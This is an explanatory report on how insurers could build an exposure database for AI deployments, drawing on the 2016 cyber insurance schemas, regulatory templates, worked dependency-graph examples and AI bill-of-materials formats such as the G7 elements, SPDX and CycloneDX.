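# Building an exposure database of AI deployment and dependencies

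## What an exposure database is and how insurers built one for cyber risk

An exposure database is a structured list of the assets or activities at risk from some kind of event, with their value and the attributes that determine which events could affect them. Insurers have kept such lists for property for decades and load them into catastrophe models, software that estimates what a hurricane or an earthquake could cost them across all their policies. The modeling firm AIR introduced a common format for property exposure in 1993, according to Verisk's *AIR's Open Data Standards*. An equivalent for artificial intelligence would record which organizations run which AI models, which suppliers they use, what other systems the models can access, and how much a failure would cost.

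A catastrophe model has three parts. The hazard part is a large set of simulated events, each with a frequency and a strength at every location. The vulnerability part relates strength to damage, such as the share of a building's value that a given wind speed destroys. The exposure part is the record of what the events could damage. For an insured warehouse on a coast, the record would hold the address, the construction (steel frame, light metal roof), the value of the building and its stock, the income the owner loses for each day it is shut, and the terms of the policy, chiefly the limit (the most the insurer will pay) and the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the owner bears). In a simulated storm, the hazard part gives a wind speed at that address, and the vulnerability part converts it into a damage ratio, say 20%. If the property is worth $10 million, the loss is $2 million,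 and the insurer owes $1.5 million after a $500,000 deductible. If the record has the wrong address or roof, that figure will be wrong even if the storm simulation is accurate.

The insurer then repeats the calculation for every other policy in the path of the same storm. Accumulation is the total exposed value that one event could hit at the same time. An insurer with a thousand warehouses in one port may have a much larger accumulation than one with a thousand warehouses scattered over a continent, even if the total insured value is the same. For property, accumulation depends mostly on distance, so insurers can estimate much of it from addresses. Addresses don't show which policyholders depend on the same software. A hospital in Ohio and a retailer in Spain can rely on the same data center without knowing of each other, and an insurer that covers both may not discover the connection until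 both file claims.

AI adds another layer to this kind of dependence. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many products and organizations build. The provider is the company that develops the model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own operations, such as a bank with an automated assistant for its customers. The bank's software usually sends requests to the model and receives answers through an interface called an API. The model runs on the machines of a host, a cloud or data-center operator that may be a third company. Some deployers use agents, which are AI systems that can take actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a file, as well as produce text. Many organizations depend on a model without having a contract with its provider, because a supplier has built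 the model into a product they buy.

### The cyber schemas of 2016

Cyber insurers faced much the same task ten years ago. They had already sold policies and feared that losses could accumulate across them, but they had no agreed way to record what their policyholders depended on. They had focused on leaks of personal and health records, which might affect one policyholder at a time. A practitioner quoted in Business Insurance (2016) doubted that underwriters understood how their risks added up, and compared the threat to asbestos. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, contrasted cyber risk, for which models were still developing, with natural catastrophes, for which data requirements were "relatively standardized" (Insurance Journal, 2016).

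The fullest answer was the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cyber Insurance Exposure Data Schema V1.0*, which appeared in early 2016. A schema is a specification of which fields a database holds and what each one means. The modeling firm RMS and a group of insurers and brokers paid for the work, and the Cambridge researchers put three drafts out for comment before settling on version 1.0. They meant the new fields as an addition to the policy records that insurers already kept. In parallel, Lloyd's agreed a shorter common core with the Cambridge centre, RMS, AIR and the trade body for its underwriters. The six categories of the Cambridge schema, and the part of each that went into the core, are these:

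| Category | Cambridge schema | Lloyd's common core |
|---|---|---|
| Peril codes | Data breach, property damage, cyber terrorism | Data breach, property damage |
| Jurisdiction | Two-letter country code | The same |
| Loss coverage | 19 types of loss that a policy may cover | Seven broader groups |
| Business sector | 20 sectors, matched to North American industry codes | The industry codes |
| Enterprise | Legal name, employees, revenue | Employees, revenue |
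| Cyber risk attributes | Confidential records held, dependence on internet, cloud and payment services, security assessment | Records held, internet dependence, cloud providers |

The stated purpose was to measure accumulation, meaning how many policies one event could hit. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies asked for the data an insurer needs to do this and left the pricing and selection of individual policies to possible later versions. Insurers were to calculate a total exposure value for each policy, which is the maximum limit less the deductible, and rank their policies by it.

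The other guiding rule was to keep the number of fields small. Every extra field takes effort to fill in, and insurers had told the researchers that they wanted to spend as little as possible. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cyber Exposure Data Schema* v0.9, a consultation draft, aimed to capture 80% of the complexity first and add the rest as people came to understand the problem better. Whether a company encrypts its confidential records matters, but the researchers left it out of the standard because insurers would struggle to verify the answer or to say how much difference encryption made. They also left out trade secrets because nobody could count them objectively, although Lloyd's included intellectual property on its list. They found no agreement among insurers on how to rate the quality of a company's security, so they let each insurer use its own score, provided that it told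 others what share of companies would earn that score.

The part of the schema closest to the AI problem is a field for cloud providers. The researchers reasoned that because many policyholders depended on a few cloud companies, even a very unlikely failure could produce many claims at once. They asked insurers to record up to three named providers for each policyholder, with the estimated value of the business interruption per hour if the service stopped. They also asked for the value of monthly transactions through up to three payment systems.

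An insurer that records which cloud provider each policyholder depends on can add up what they would lose in an outage at any one provider. Suppose it covers a retailer that loses $40,000 for every hour without provider A, a law firm that loses $5,000 an hour without A, and a freight company that loses $100,000 an hour without provider B. An outage at A puts $45,000 an hour at risk, or $540,000 over twelve hours, before deductibles and limits. Without the providers' names, the insurer would have only the total of $145,000 an hour, which overstates the loss from an outage at either provider and doesn't show which policyholders would claim together.

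Few companies know their hourly loss, though. To measure each company's use of a provider, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies turned to the monthly cloud bill, which it called "the clearest metric of usage and productivity dependency". The bill is convenient because it is already in the company's accounts and names the provider. But it measures usage better than dependence. A company may spend heavily on storing archives that it could do without for a week, and very little on the service that takes its orders. The same problem will arise with AI, because an expensive process can depend on a model that costs little.

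### What became of the standards

A schema contains no data itself, so Lloyd's director of performance management, Tom Bolt, wrote to the major brokers asking them to try to supply the core data, according to Insurance Business' *Lloyd’s appeals to brokers for help on cyber*. RMS built the Cambridge schema into its system for managing cyber accumulation. AIR's parent company, Verisk, released a separate cyber standard, which it still offers. Many of the standard's fields are optional, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber exposure data standard released*. Optional fields make a standard easier to adopt, but they also make its totals less reliable, because an insurer can add up its exposure to a cloud provider only across the policies that name their provider.

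Oasis, a non-profit that maintains open-source software for catastrophe modeling, released a third format, a cyber schema, in February 2023. It has since merged the schema into its main exposure format, alongside property and liability, according to Oasis LMF's *ODS OpenExposureData*.

Getting insurers to use the same fields has gone more slowly. In April 2025, nine years after the common core, Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA calls for collective market approach to cyber exposure management* (2025) was still urging the market's syndicates (the groups of investors and underwriters who write its policies) to adopt a standard set of "primary" cyber characteristics. A few months earlier, Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA publishes new framework for under-modelled cyber exposures* (2025) had said that insurers had modeled cloud failure and widespread ransomware intensively but knew much less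 about newer kinds of systemic event. The 2016 schemas had dedicated fields for only a few scenarios, and cloud failure was one of them. That doesn't prove the field led to the modeling, but it suggests that a modest, early standard can help insurers make progress on the dependencies it names while leaving them without data on new ones.

### Why insurers want the same for AI

A growing number of insurance firms and researchers think the next one is the foundation model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful version of this argument. It uses public documents to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, policy lines and exclusions. Most of the threats pose familiar insurance problems, the paper finds. For example, an AI system that invents a legal citation harms one client of one firm, and several insurers already advertise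 cover for that sort of error. The only problem the paper identifies as new is concentration on a few foundation models.

Their reasoning starts from how insurance works. An insurer can predict its yearly claims because most of them are independent of one another: one policyholder's fire has nothing to do with the next one's. When thousands of policyholders use the same model, a fault in it can break that independence. A hurricane breaks it too, but a hurricane comes from outside, and its strength is something people can measure. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has no such outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. It might be an update that makes the model err on a certain class of requests, a security hole in the machines that serve it, or a regulator's order to withdraw it. The possible loss keeps growing with the number of users, and a premium large enough to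 cover the worst case would be more than anyone would pay. They found no public product that covers this accumulation across insurers. (They coded what insurers advertise, not the wording of signed contracts, so private arrangements could exist.)

Leung and colleagues overstate the case when they write as if every user of a failed model would have grounds for a claim at the same moment. Even in a complete outage, one deployer might switch to another model within a minute, another might have a policy that pays only after a waiting period of some hours, and a third might use the model to draft internal emails and lose an afternoon's work. A faulty update would affect fewer deployers still, because it reaches only those who send the affected kind of request and act on the answer. The size of the accumulation therefore depends on facts about each deployer, which an exposure database is meant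 to record.

The lack of such facts already hinders one financial remedy, the catastrophe bond. Investors in these bonds take on the risk of a disaster in return for interest, and the bond pays out when a measured trigger occurs, such as wind reaching a set speed. Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger, since a provider's outage may not correspond closely to insured losses. Determining how closely they correspond requires knowing who depended on the provider at the time, and for what.

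Brokers have been issuing similar warnings all year. In March, Gallagher Re, which arranges reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves), released a white paper with MIT and the AI insurance firm Testudo (Mixides, 2026). Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, summarizes its argument that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, without the limits of place and time that contain a natural catastrophe, and that the accumulated losses would be hard to model with existing methods. In the firm's own account, *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, Hill and Pocock add that contracts often cap what an AI vendor owes its customers, so much of the loss stays with the deployers. An insurer that covers no AI companies may still hold a good deal of AI risk through the ordinary businesses it insures.

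Aon, another large broker, gave a similar warning in November about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Aon executive Kevin Kalinich had earlier told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at a single customer but could not readily price a provider's mistake that reached many customers at once (cited in Leung and colleagues). In their research, Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even where the providers differ (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*).

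Brokers and insurers earn money from new kinds of cover, which is a reason to discount their urgency about AI risk, though not necessarily the mechanism they describe. CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, said in June that dependence on cloud infrastructure was still a larger systemic threat than AI, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cloud risk still outweighs AI as a systemic cyber threat, says CyberCube* (2026). The two risks overlap, because an AI model that runs in a cloud fails when the cloud does. An insurer that kept separate lists of cloud and AI dependence could count the same loss twice, or miss that two providers share a host.

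### What vendors already sell

As of December 2026, no modeler, broker or insurer appears to have published a data standard for AI exposure, and the industry is still calling for the work to be done. In *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting*, the press release for an April 2026 report, CyberCube urged modelers to start including AI in their models. It argued that if businesses come to run their core operations on AI, modelers will have to represent compute, cloud and model providers explicitly as shared points of failure.

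Some commercial products supply part of the data an AI exposure database would need, though the main evidence for what they do is their makers' descriptions. The earliest is from Parametrix, which monitors cloud outages for insurers. In March 2024 it extended this monitoring to AI services such as ChatGPT, a launch covered in Insurance Edge's *Concerned About AI Services Going Down?* (2024). Parametrix claims that insurers could use the data to sell policies that pay out when an AI service is down. These outage records describe the provider's side of an event. To calculate its accumulation from them, an insurer must also know which of its policyholders use the service and what an hour without it costs them.

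CyberCube sells exposure databases for estimating losses across the whole cyber insurance industry, according to FF News' *CyberCube Launches World's First Exposure Databases to Enrich Cyber Modeling*. The "world's first" claim is the company's own. CyberCube also developed a tool with the reinsurer SCOR for comparing and checking the exposure data that insurers submit when they buy reinsurance, according to Coverager's *CyberCube launches Exposure Manager*. An insurer could plausibly extend these cyber products to AI, much as the Cambridge researchers extended ordinary policy records to cyber risk, but someone would first have to collect the names of the AI models in use.

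If KYND is right, that collection has hardly begun. KYND sells cyber risk intelligence to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. It says that companies often adopt AI tools without mentioning them when they buy insurance, so an insurer can build up a hidden accumulation of risk when several policyholders rely on the same model or platform (Mixides, 2026, *KYND warns insurers of growing hidden AI accumulation risk*). KYND also says that 77% of organizations use ChatGPT. Even if that figure is accurate, an insurer cannot use it to identify which policyholders would have to stop work if ChatGPT went down.

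## What a record of AI exposure has to contain

The basic unit of the database is a deployment, meaning one AI system doing one job at one organization. An insurer needs a record of each deployment, not just each company, to find out which policyholders would have to stop work without a particular model. For example, a bank may pay one provider for a model that it uses both to draft internal memos and to screen payments for fraud. Losing memo drafting for an hour would do the bank almost no harm, but losing fraud screening for an hour could force it to hold up payments.

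The fields below are a proposal, since the industry has no agreed standard. They build on the Cambridge cyber schema of 2016 and on three official templates. US federal agencies report their AI uses under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office. Financial firms in the European Union list their technology suppliers in a register that follows *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). OSFI, Canada's financial regulator, will expect the institutions it supervises to track their models under *Guideline E-23* from May 2027. Of the three, only the European register helps supervisors find suppliers on which many firms depend, and even that one doesn't measure the firms' potential losses in money.

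| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Organization and sector | Legal name, standard company identifier, industry code, country | Who bears the loss, and under which law? |
| Business function | The job the AI does, and whether it is on trial or in live use | What stops or goes wrong? |
| Model and version | Exact model, version, and whether it updates automatically | Does a given defect reach this deployment? |
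| Supply route | Provider, host, gateway, intermediate supplier | Whose failure reaches this deployment? |
| Permissions | What the system can read, change or trigger | What could it do in error, or under an attacker's control? |
| Integrations | The other systems it connects to | Where could the damage spread? |
| Human review | Share of outputs that people check before they take effect | Would anyone catch a mistake? |
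| Fallback | Named alternative, what it runs on, tested switching time, share of the work it can carry | How long would the loss last? |
| Value at stake | Dollars per hour of interruption; dollars per decision and decisions per hour | How much could the organization lose? |
| Evidence | Source, date and confidence for each entry | How far can an analyst rely on it? |

### Describing a deployment

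The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies considered a full legal name the simplest way to identify a policyholder. An AI record names several companies, and people write company names in different ways. A computer would treat "Google", "Google Cloud" and "Google LLC" as three suppliers and split one accumulation into three. European financial firms avoid this by giving a standard code for each corporate supplier, usually the 20-character legal entity identifier. They also record the supplier's ultimate parent company.

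The federal template is a good model for recording the business function. Agencies describe the problem the AI is meant to solve and what it outputs, and say whether the use is in development, on trial, in operation or retired. Recording the stage keeps experiments from inflating the total, since a trial can usually be switched off with little disruption.

The same OMB template asks for the vendor's name but has no field for the model's version, the host or an alternative provider. With only a vendor's name, an analyst can't tell which agencies would receive a faulty update. OSFI asks for the version, at least for models that pose more than a negligible risk. Deployers should also record whether the version is fixed, because software often requests a model by a general name and lets the provider choose the version.

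Permissions are what an AI system can technically read, change or trigger, and integrations are its working connections to other systems, such as email or a customer database. An assistant that can read a customer's orders might reveal them to the wrong person, and if it can also issue refunds, it might give money away. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards institute, recommends inventories of models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. The recommendation is part of the draft's advice on using AI for cyber defense, but it would suit any agent. In spring 2026, NIST was still analyzing the more than 1,400 comments it had received on the draft, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026).

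None of the three templates has a field for how often a person checks an output before it takes effect. (The "model reviewer" in the Canadian inventory assesses the model itself.) A yes-or-no field would be of little use, because it would record the same answer for a clerk who approves 20 payments an hour as for one who approves 600 and has no time to read them. The entry should give the share of outputs that people check and, if known, the time they spend on each.

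A record needs two measures of the value at stake. The Cambridge schema has a figure per hour, which suits an outage because the loss grows with its length. When a model keeps running but gives wrong answers, the loss depends on the decisions made with it, so the record also needs the value of those decisions. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve 50 loans of $10,000 each hour. An hour's outage might cost the lender $2,000 in lost business, but $500,000 of lending an hour depends on the model being right. The European register can't supply either figure, because firms rate the impact of losing a service as low, medium or high. Each firm also defines those ratings itself, so nobody can add them together.

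### Fallback and switching time

A fallback is a tested alternative, human or machine, that can take over when a model is unavailable or wrong. Suppose a firm has $10,000 an hour at stake and its provider is down for 12 hours. Without a fallback, it has $120,000 at risk. If it can switch to another model in two hours, and that model can carry 70% of the work, it loses two full hours and 30% of the remaining ten, or $50,000. For an interruption of *T* hours, a value of *v* per hour, a switching time of *s* hours and a fallback that carries a share *f* of the work, the amount at risk is

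*v* × [min(*T*, *s*) + (1 − *f*) × max(0, *T* − *s*)]

The database therefore needs *s* and *f* as well as the hourly value. Of the published templates, the EU register comes closest to supplying them. For services that support critical or important functions, the European Commission requires firms to rate how heavily they rely on the service and how easily they could replace the supplier, each on a four-step scale. Firms also report whether they have an exit plan, whether they have identified another supplier, and the recovery time objective for each function, in hours.

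Loading these entries straight into a catastrophe model would cause serious errors. The recovery time is a target, which the firm may never have tested. Firms enter 1 for anything under an hour, so a system that switches in seconds looks the same as a team that needs 50 minutes. Worse, they enter 0 if they have set no objective, which the model would treat as instant recovery unless the program handles those entries separately. A rating such as "easily substitutable" can't go into the formula at all, because it gives neither a time nor a share of the work.

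The register makes the name of the alternative supplier optional, although it may be the most useful entry for assessing accumulation. If a thousand firms plan to switch from one provider to the same alternative, that alternative may not have enough machines to serve them all. Each firm may have tested its switch properly, but while the others were still using the original provider. With the names, an analyst can add up the demand that would arrive at each alternative and identify any fallback that runs on the same host as the model it is supposed to replace.

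A fallback may also work for only one kind of failure. OSFI expects institutions to have contingency plans for models that become unavailable, perform worse, or fail outright. Software can detect in seconds that a model has stopped answering, but people may take days to notice that its answers have become worse. In that case, the switching time should count from the moment they notice.

### Why the data form a graph

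A spreadsheet with one row per firm and a column for the AI provider works for firms that buy directly from the provider. But many firms depend on a provider indirectly, through a supplier's product, and they may leave the column blank or write the supplier's name. Adding columns only partly solves this, because supply chains differ in length and one product may use several models.

The natural structure for an exposure database is a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by links (edges). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) represents the AI industry this way, with organizations as nodes. A directed edge runs from an upstream organization to a downstream one that it supplies with something such as a model or computing power. A node's descendants are all the organizations it supplies, directly or through other organizations. If a provider fails, the failure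 might affect any of its descendants.

An example with four invented firms shows what a graph adds. One of the firms uses a gateway, which is software or a service that passes requests from applications to one or more models.

| Firm | How it gets its AI | At stake per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Contracts with provider P1, whose model it uses through host H | $10,000 |
| B | Buys a product from supplier S, which runs on P1 without H | $6,000 |
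| C | Contracts with provider P2, whose model it uses through host H | $8,000 |
| D | Has a gateway that uses P1 without H, and switches to P2 through H if P1 fails | $4,000 |

Suppose P1's model becomes unavailable everywhere. An insurer that looks only at direct contracts finds firms A and D, with a combined exposure of $14,000 an hour. D's gateway switches to P2, so the insurer subtracts D's $4,000 and estimates the exposure at $10,000 an hour. But the graph has an edge from P1 to supplier S and another from S to firm B, so B stops too. B adds $6,000, which brings the true exposure to $16,000 an hour.

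Even more depends on host H. It is a common dependency, meaning something several deployers rely on, so its failure affects them at the same time. A and C use different providers and would look unconnected in a list of providers, but an outage at H stops both and costs $18,000 an hour. D keeps working because its usual route to P1 avoids H.

Adding the two totals gives $34,000 an hour, more than all four firms together could lose, because it counts Firm A twice. If P1 and H failed at the same time, A, B and C would lose $24,000 an hour. D's gateway protects it when only one of the two fails, but if both failed, D would lose its $4,000 an hour as well, because its fallback runs through H.

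The database has to mark each input as required or as one of a group of alternatives. Otherwise, a search that follows the edges downstream would wrongly count D, because it is a descendant of P1, and give $20,000. A deployment fails if any required input fails, or if every alternative in a group fails. The analyst marks the failed node, applies this rule downstream, and repeats until no further node fails. The repetition matters because dependencies can form cycles, which Cen and colleagues also describe. For example, a host might use a provider's model to manage the machines the provider depends on.

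Their map covers many kinds of relationship, including investment and competition, and an analyst can filter it by type or date. For an outage, only the edges that carry a working service matter. An exposure database also needs finer nodes than theirs, because a map of organizations could connect a bank to P1 without showing whether the bank uses the model to screen payments or draft newsletters. Models need their own nodes too, since developers often build one model from another and can carry a flaw from the first into the second. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of government cybersecurity agencies, includes a model's descent from other models in its guidelines for AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what an AI system contains.

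Ordinary tables can store a graph, and European financial firms already use them to record part of one. They give a direct supplier rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on down the chain. For each subcontractor they also name the company that receives its service, so each of these rows is an edge in the graph. Shared contract numbers and identifiers link the tables, which lets a supervisor trace a subcontractor to the business functions that rely on it. In the European Commission's example, supplier X provides services A and B but uses subcontractor Y only for B. A single column of supplier names would lose that distinction. However, the firms generally have to list subcontractors only for critical or important functions, and the tables have no field for an AI model.

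A graph is also easier to keep up to date. If supplier S moves its product from P1 to P2, someone changes one edge. In a spreadsheet, they would have to find and correct the row of every firm that buys the product.

### Which fields matter in which failure

The $16,000 figure is for one kind of event. Other failures at P1 affect a different set of firms, and an analyst needs different fields to identify those firms.

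| Failure | Fields that matter most | Who is exposed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of P1's model everywhere | Supply route, fallback, value per hour | A and B |
| Faulty update to P1's model | Version, automatic updates, human review, value per decision | A, B and D, if they run the new version |
| Attacker takes control of P1's service | Supply route, permissions, integrations | Whichever of A, B and D use the affected service, plus the systems connected to them |
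| Regulator orders P1's model withdrawn | Country, business function, model, switching time | Those of A, B and D that the order covers |

Firm D shows why one measure of exposure is not enough. In an outage, it looks like the best protected of P1's users. After a faulty update, it may be no better off than the others, because P1 still responds and the gateway therefore doesn't switch. Firm A could then be safer than D if A has pinned its version or its staff check every answer.

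The hourly values are almost useless for estimating the harm an attack could do. A firm that would lose $500 an hour without its assistant may have given the assistant access to its whole customer database. The number of records the assistant can access is a better measure of that harm, and cyber insurers already record how many records each policyholder holds.

A legal withdrawal could last for months and might cover only some uses of a model, such as medical ones, in one country. It then matters whether a firm can change models permanently. D can use its gateway to send requests to another model on the first day. B can do little until supplier S moves the product to another model, so B's record should give S's switching time.

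The definition of an outage must specify which machines fail. If P1's own machines fail but the copy of its model on host H keeps running, firm A can carry on, and the amount at risk falls from $16,000 to $6,000. The database should therefore record a model's developer and the company that runs it separately, even when they are the same company.

### How many fields to ask for

Hardly any organization would complete the full record for every deployment. Some couldn't, because the AI inside systems bought from others may not be easy to identify, as NIST warns. The Cambridge researchers kept their cyber schema small so that insurers would fill it in, and the officials responsible for the newer templates have also made compromises.

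OMB decided that it was "impracticable" to require a separate report on every ordinary commercial product with AI in it. Unless a use is high-impact, agencies may report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code, sorting email and managing security controls. This saves a lot of paperwork and reduces public transparency only a little, but an exposure database needs separate reports on these uses because many offices are likely to depend on the same few models for them.

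OSFI uses two tiers. Institutions keep six basic items on every model, including its owner, developer and risk rating, and add eleven more, including its version and dependencies, only if the risk is not negligible. This is a sensible way to save effort, but each institution judges the risk from its own position. If 5,000 firms would each lose $200 an hour without the same writing tool, each may reasonably call the risk negligible, while an insurer that covers them all is exposed to losses of $1 million an hour. The fields used to group deployments, above all the product and its supplier, therefore have to be in the basic tier.

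The EU asks for much more, and it held a trial run in 2024. Almost 1,000 financial firms submitted registers, and only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks (EBA 2024). That figure makes the result look worse than it was, because half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, and firms took part on a "best effort" basis before official reporting began. The trial shows that firms can fill in a long form with mostly small errors. But even a small error can do a lot of harm in linked tables, since one wrong identifier for a subcontractor can hide every firm that depends on that subcontractor.

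The best compromise for AI seems to be a short core record for every deployment and the full record for the largest. The core record would list the organization, the function, the product and its direct supplier, the value per hour, any named fallback, and the source and date of the information. For any agent that can move money or change records, it should also list the agent's permissions, because the agent's hourly value may be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

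The graph reduces the information lost by doing this, because firm B doesn't have to know which model its product uses. Firm B names the product, supplier S reports once that the product runs on P1, and the database applies that answer to every customer using the product. Some other fields need no questionnaire. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies pointed out that insurers could get employee numbers from commercial data services and the revenue of publicly traded companies from their annual reports.

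If a supplier refuses to answer, the database should record "unknown" and the reason, not a blank or a zero. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends the same for a model's version when its producer doesn't provide one. If S won't name its model, an insurer can report $10,000 an hour at risk from P1 and up to $6,000 more that it cannot rule out. If the insurer treats the missing answer as zero, it will report only the $10,000 it had already found from direct contracts.

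## AI bills of materials

An insurer wouldn't have to guess about supplier S if S published a list of what its product contains. Many software companies already produce such a list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), or "SBOM for AI" in official guidance, also lists the models and datasets in an AI system.

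### From software components to models

Developers build most programs partly from libraries, packages of ready-made code that often depend on further libraries. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components, then the components they depend on, level by level. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in 13 other countries. It calls for each entry to give the component's name, version, producer, identifiers, license, dependencies and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

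Suppose researchers find a security flaw in version 2.3 of a library that compresses images. A company with SBOMs for its software can search all of them for that version. It may find the library inside a reporting tool in its payroll system, although nobody at the company had heard of the library. The search follows the same kind of graph as an exposure database, but inside a single product.

An ordinary SBOM for a chatbot would list the library that sends requests to P1's model, but might not list the model itself. Yet the chatbot's answers depend mostly on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. An AIBOM adds entries for both. It doesn't replace the SBOM, because an AI system still contains ordinary software that can fail.

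### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 voluntary "minimum elements" for an AIBOM, grouped into seven clusters. The agencies state that the list creates no requirements, standards or legislation.

| Cluster (number of elements) | What it covers | Use in an exposure database |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Who made the document, when, with which tool; how components depend on one another | Evidence, supply route |
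| System-level properties (9) | The product's name, producer, version and components; its data flows; its intended application | Supply route, integrations, business function |
| Models (13) | Each model's name, producer, version, hash, license, training, limitations and descent | Model and version |
| Datasets (10) | Each dataset's source, content, sensitivity and license | Tracing a flaw in shared training data |
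| Key performance indicators (2) | Security test results; operating figures such as uptime and response time | Past reliability, but not the cost of a failure |
| Security properties (4) | Security controls, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities | Some hints about permissions |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware | Shared libraries |

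The most useful element for measuring accumulation is the system's data flow, because it includes the APIs of external services. A complete entry would show that S's product sends requests to P1. No element is specifically for the cloud company that hosts a model, although an analyst might identify the company from the API's address. The hash usually doesn't help with a model behind an API, because the provider keeps the file. The agencies tell authors who don't have the file to enter "unknown".

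They also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how much an AI system decides for itself. They recognized that it could help people judge the damage from a compromised system, but decided not to list it separately and noted that different countries may address it in different ways. This is the most serious omission for measuring exposure, because a chatbot that suggests refunds could have almost the same AIBOM as one that pays them.

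Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a minimum. They also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. If one supplier enters "access controls" and another links to a 40-page security policy, a program can't compare or add up their answers. Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, makes these criticisms as a supporter of AIBOMs.

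### How the two main formats describe a model behind an API

The G7 agencies left the choice of file format open. The two most common are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both can describe a model that a company downloads and runs, but they less easily describe one it only reaches over the internet, which is the case an exposure database most needs to cover.

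SPDX 3.0 treats a model as a kind of software package. According to the technical summary in nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, the model's entry must include a supplier, version, purpose, release time and download location. A field for autonomy is optional. P1's customers have no download location to enter, because they never receive the model. In January 2026 the SPDX project released a first candidate for version 3.1, which extends the format to services, hardware and operations (SPDX, 2026). The project describes the services part as a way to record metadata about online services across organizational boundaries, which suits a hosted model much better.

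CycloneDX already lists models and external APIs in separate parts of the document. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* advises authors always to declare a model as a component, and the guide's main examples are models in public repositories, each identified by the exact revision of its files. CycloneDX treats external APIs as services, with fields for each service's address, whether it requires authentication, and what kinds of data flow in which direction. Authors can link components to the services they depend on, and services to other services. They can also mark each part of the inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown, so that a reader can distinguish a product with no external services from one whose author did not check for them. CycloneDX version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025, as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

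CycloneDX currently has the better structure for recording exposure, but its flexibility makes entries from different suppliers hard to match. One supplier may list P1's model as a component, a second may list P1's API as a service without naming the model, and a third may do both. A search for the model's name would miss the second supplier, so an analyst who wants to know what would stop working in an outage should also search for the provider and the API's address. The address isn't enough to identify who is exposed to a faulty update, because P1 may offer several models at the same address.

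### An invented entry for a chatbot

Suppose S sells a customer service chatbot called HelpDesk, and firm B uses it. The table shows a simplified CycloneDX-style AIBOM for HelpDesk and the exposure fields from the previous section that the AIBOM would fill.

| Part of the AIBOM | Invented entry | Exposure field it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Product | HelpDesk 4.2, made by supplier S | Supply route |
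| Intended application | Customer service | Business function, in part |
| Model | P1-Large, version "latest", hash unknown | Model and version, in part |
| External service | P1's API; customer messages go out, answers come back | Supply route |
| External service | Customer's order system; order details come in, refund requests go out | Integrations, in part |
| Library | An open-source package for building chatbots, version 2.1 | Supply route (a possible common dependency) |
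| Author and date | Supplier S, March 3, 2026 | Evidence |
| Completeness | Services complete, libraries incomplete | Evidence |

Of the ten exposure fields, this AIBOM fills two well (supply route and evidence) and three in part. It leaves five empty: the organization that uses the product, its permissions, human review, fallback and the value at stake. Integrations count as partly filled because HelpDesk can connect to an order system, but the AIBOM doesn't show whether firm B has connected it.

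Even so, the entry supplies the edge from P1 to S, which was the hardest to find in the earlier example. An insurer that knows B uses HelpDesk can now add B's $6,000 an hour to its exposure to P1 without asking B about models.

### How well the SPDX profile holds up

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers wrote the AI part of SPDX. The working group formed in 2021 and by May 2024 had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom attended more than six. It considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. Each field had to be relevant, practical to record and generally agreed on. Practitioners resisted early drafts that tried to cover everything, because most organizations don't keep such detailed information. Cyber insurers had reached much the same conclusion about their own form in 2016.

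The group's members and outside partners then tested the result in four ways:

- **Regulation.** The format had a place for 13 of the 14 kinds of information that two articles of the EU AI Act require. The exception was the list of parties involved in testing.
- **Published needs.** The researchers drew 46 requirements from eight studies of compliance, open-source risk and supply chains, and the format could represent all of them.
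- **Interviews.** They asked ten practitioners, who had not seen the fields, what they wanted to know about AI systems. The format covered everything except configuration and deployment.
- **A company trial.** At a large multinational software company, the fields covered every item in the internal ethics and legal checklists. Automatic collection filled 40% of the fields for models from third parties.

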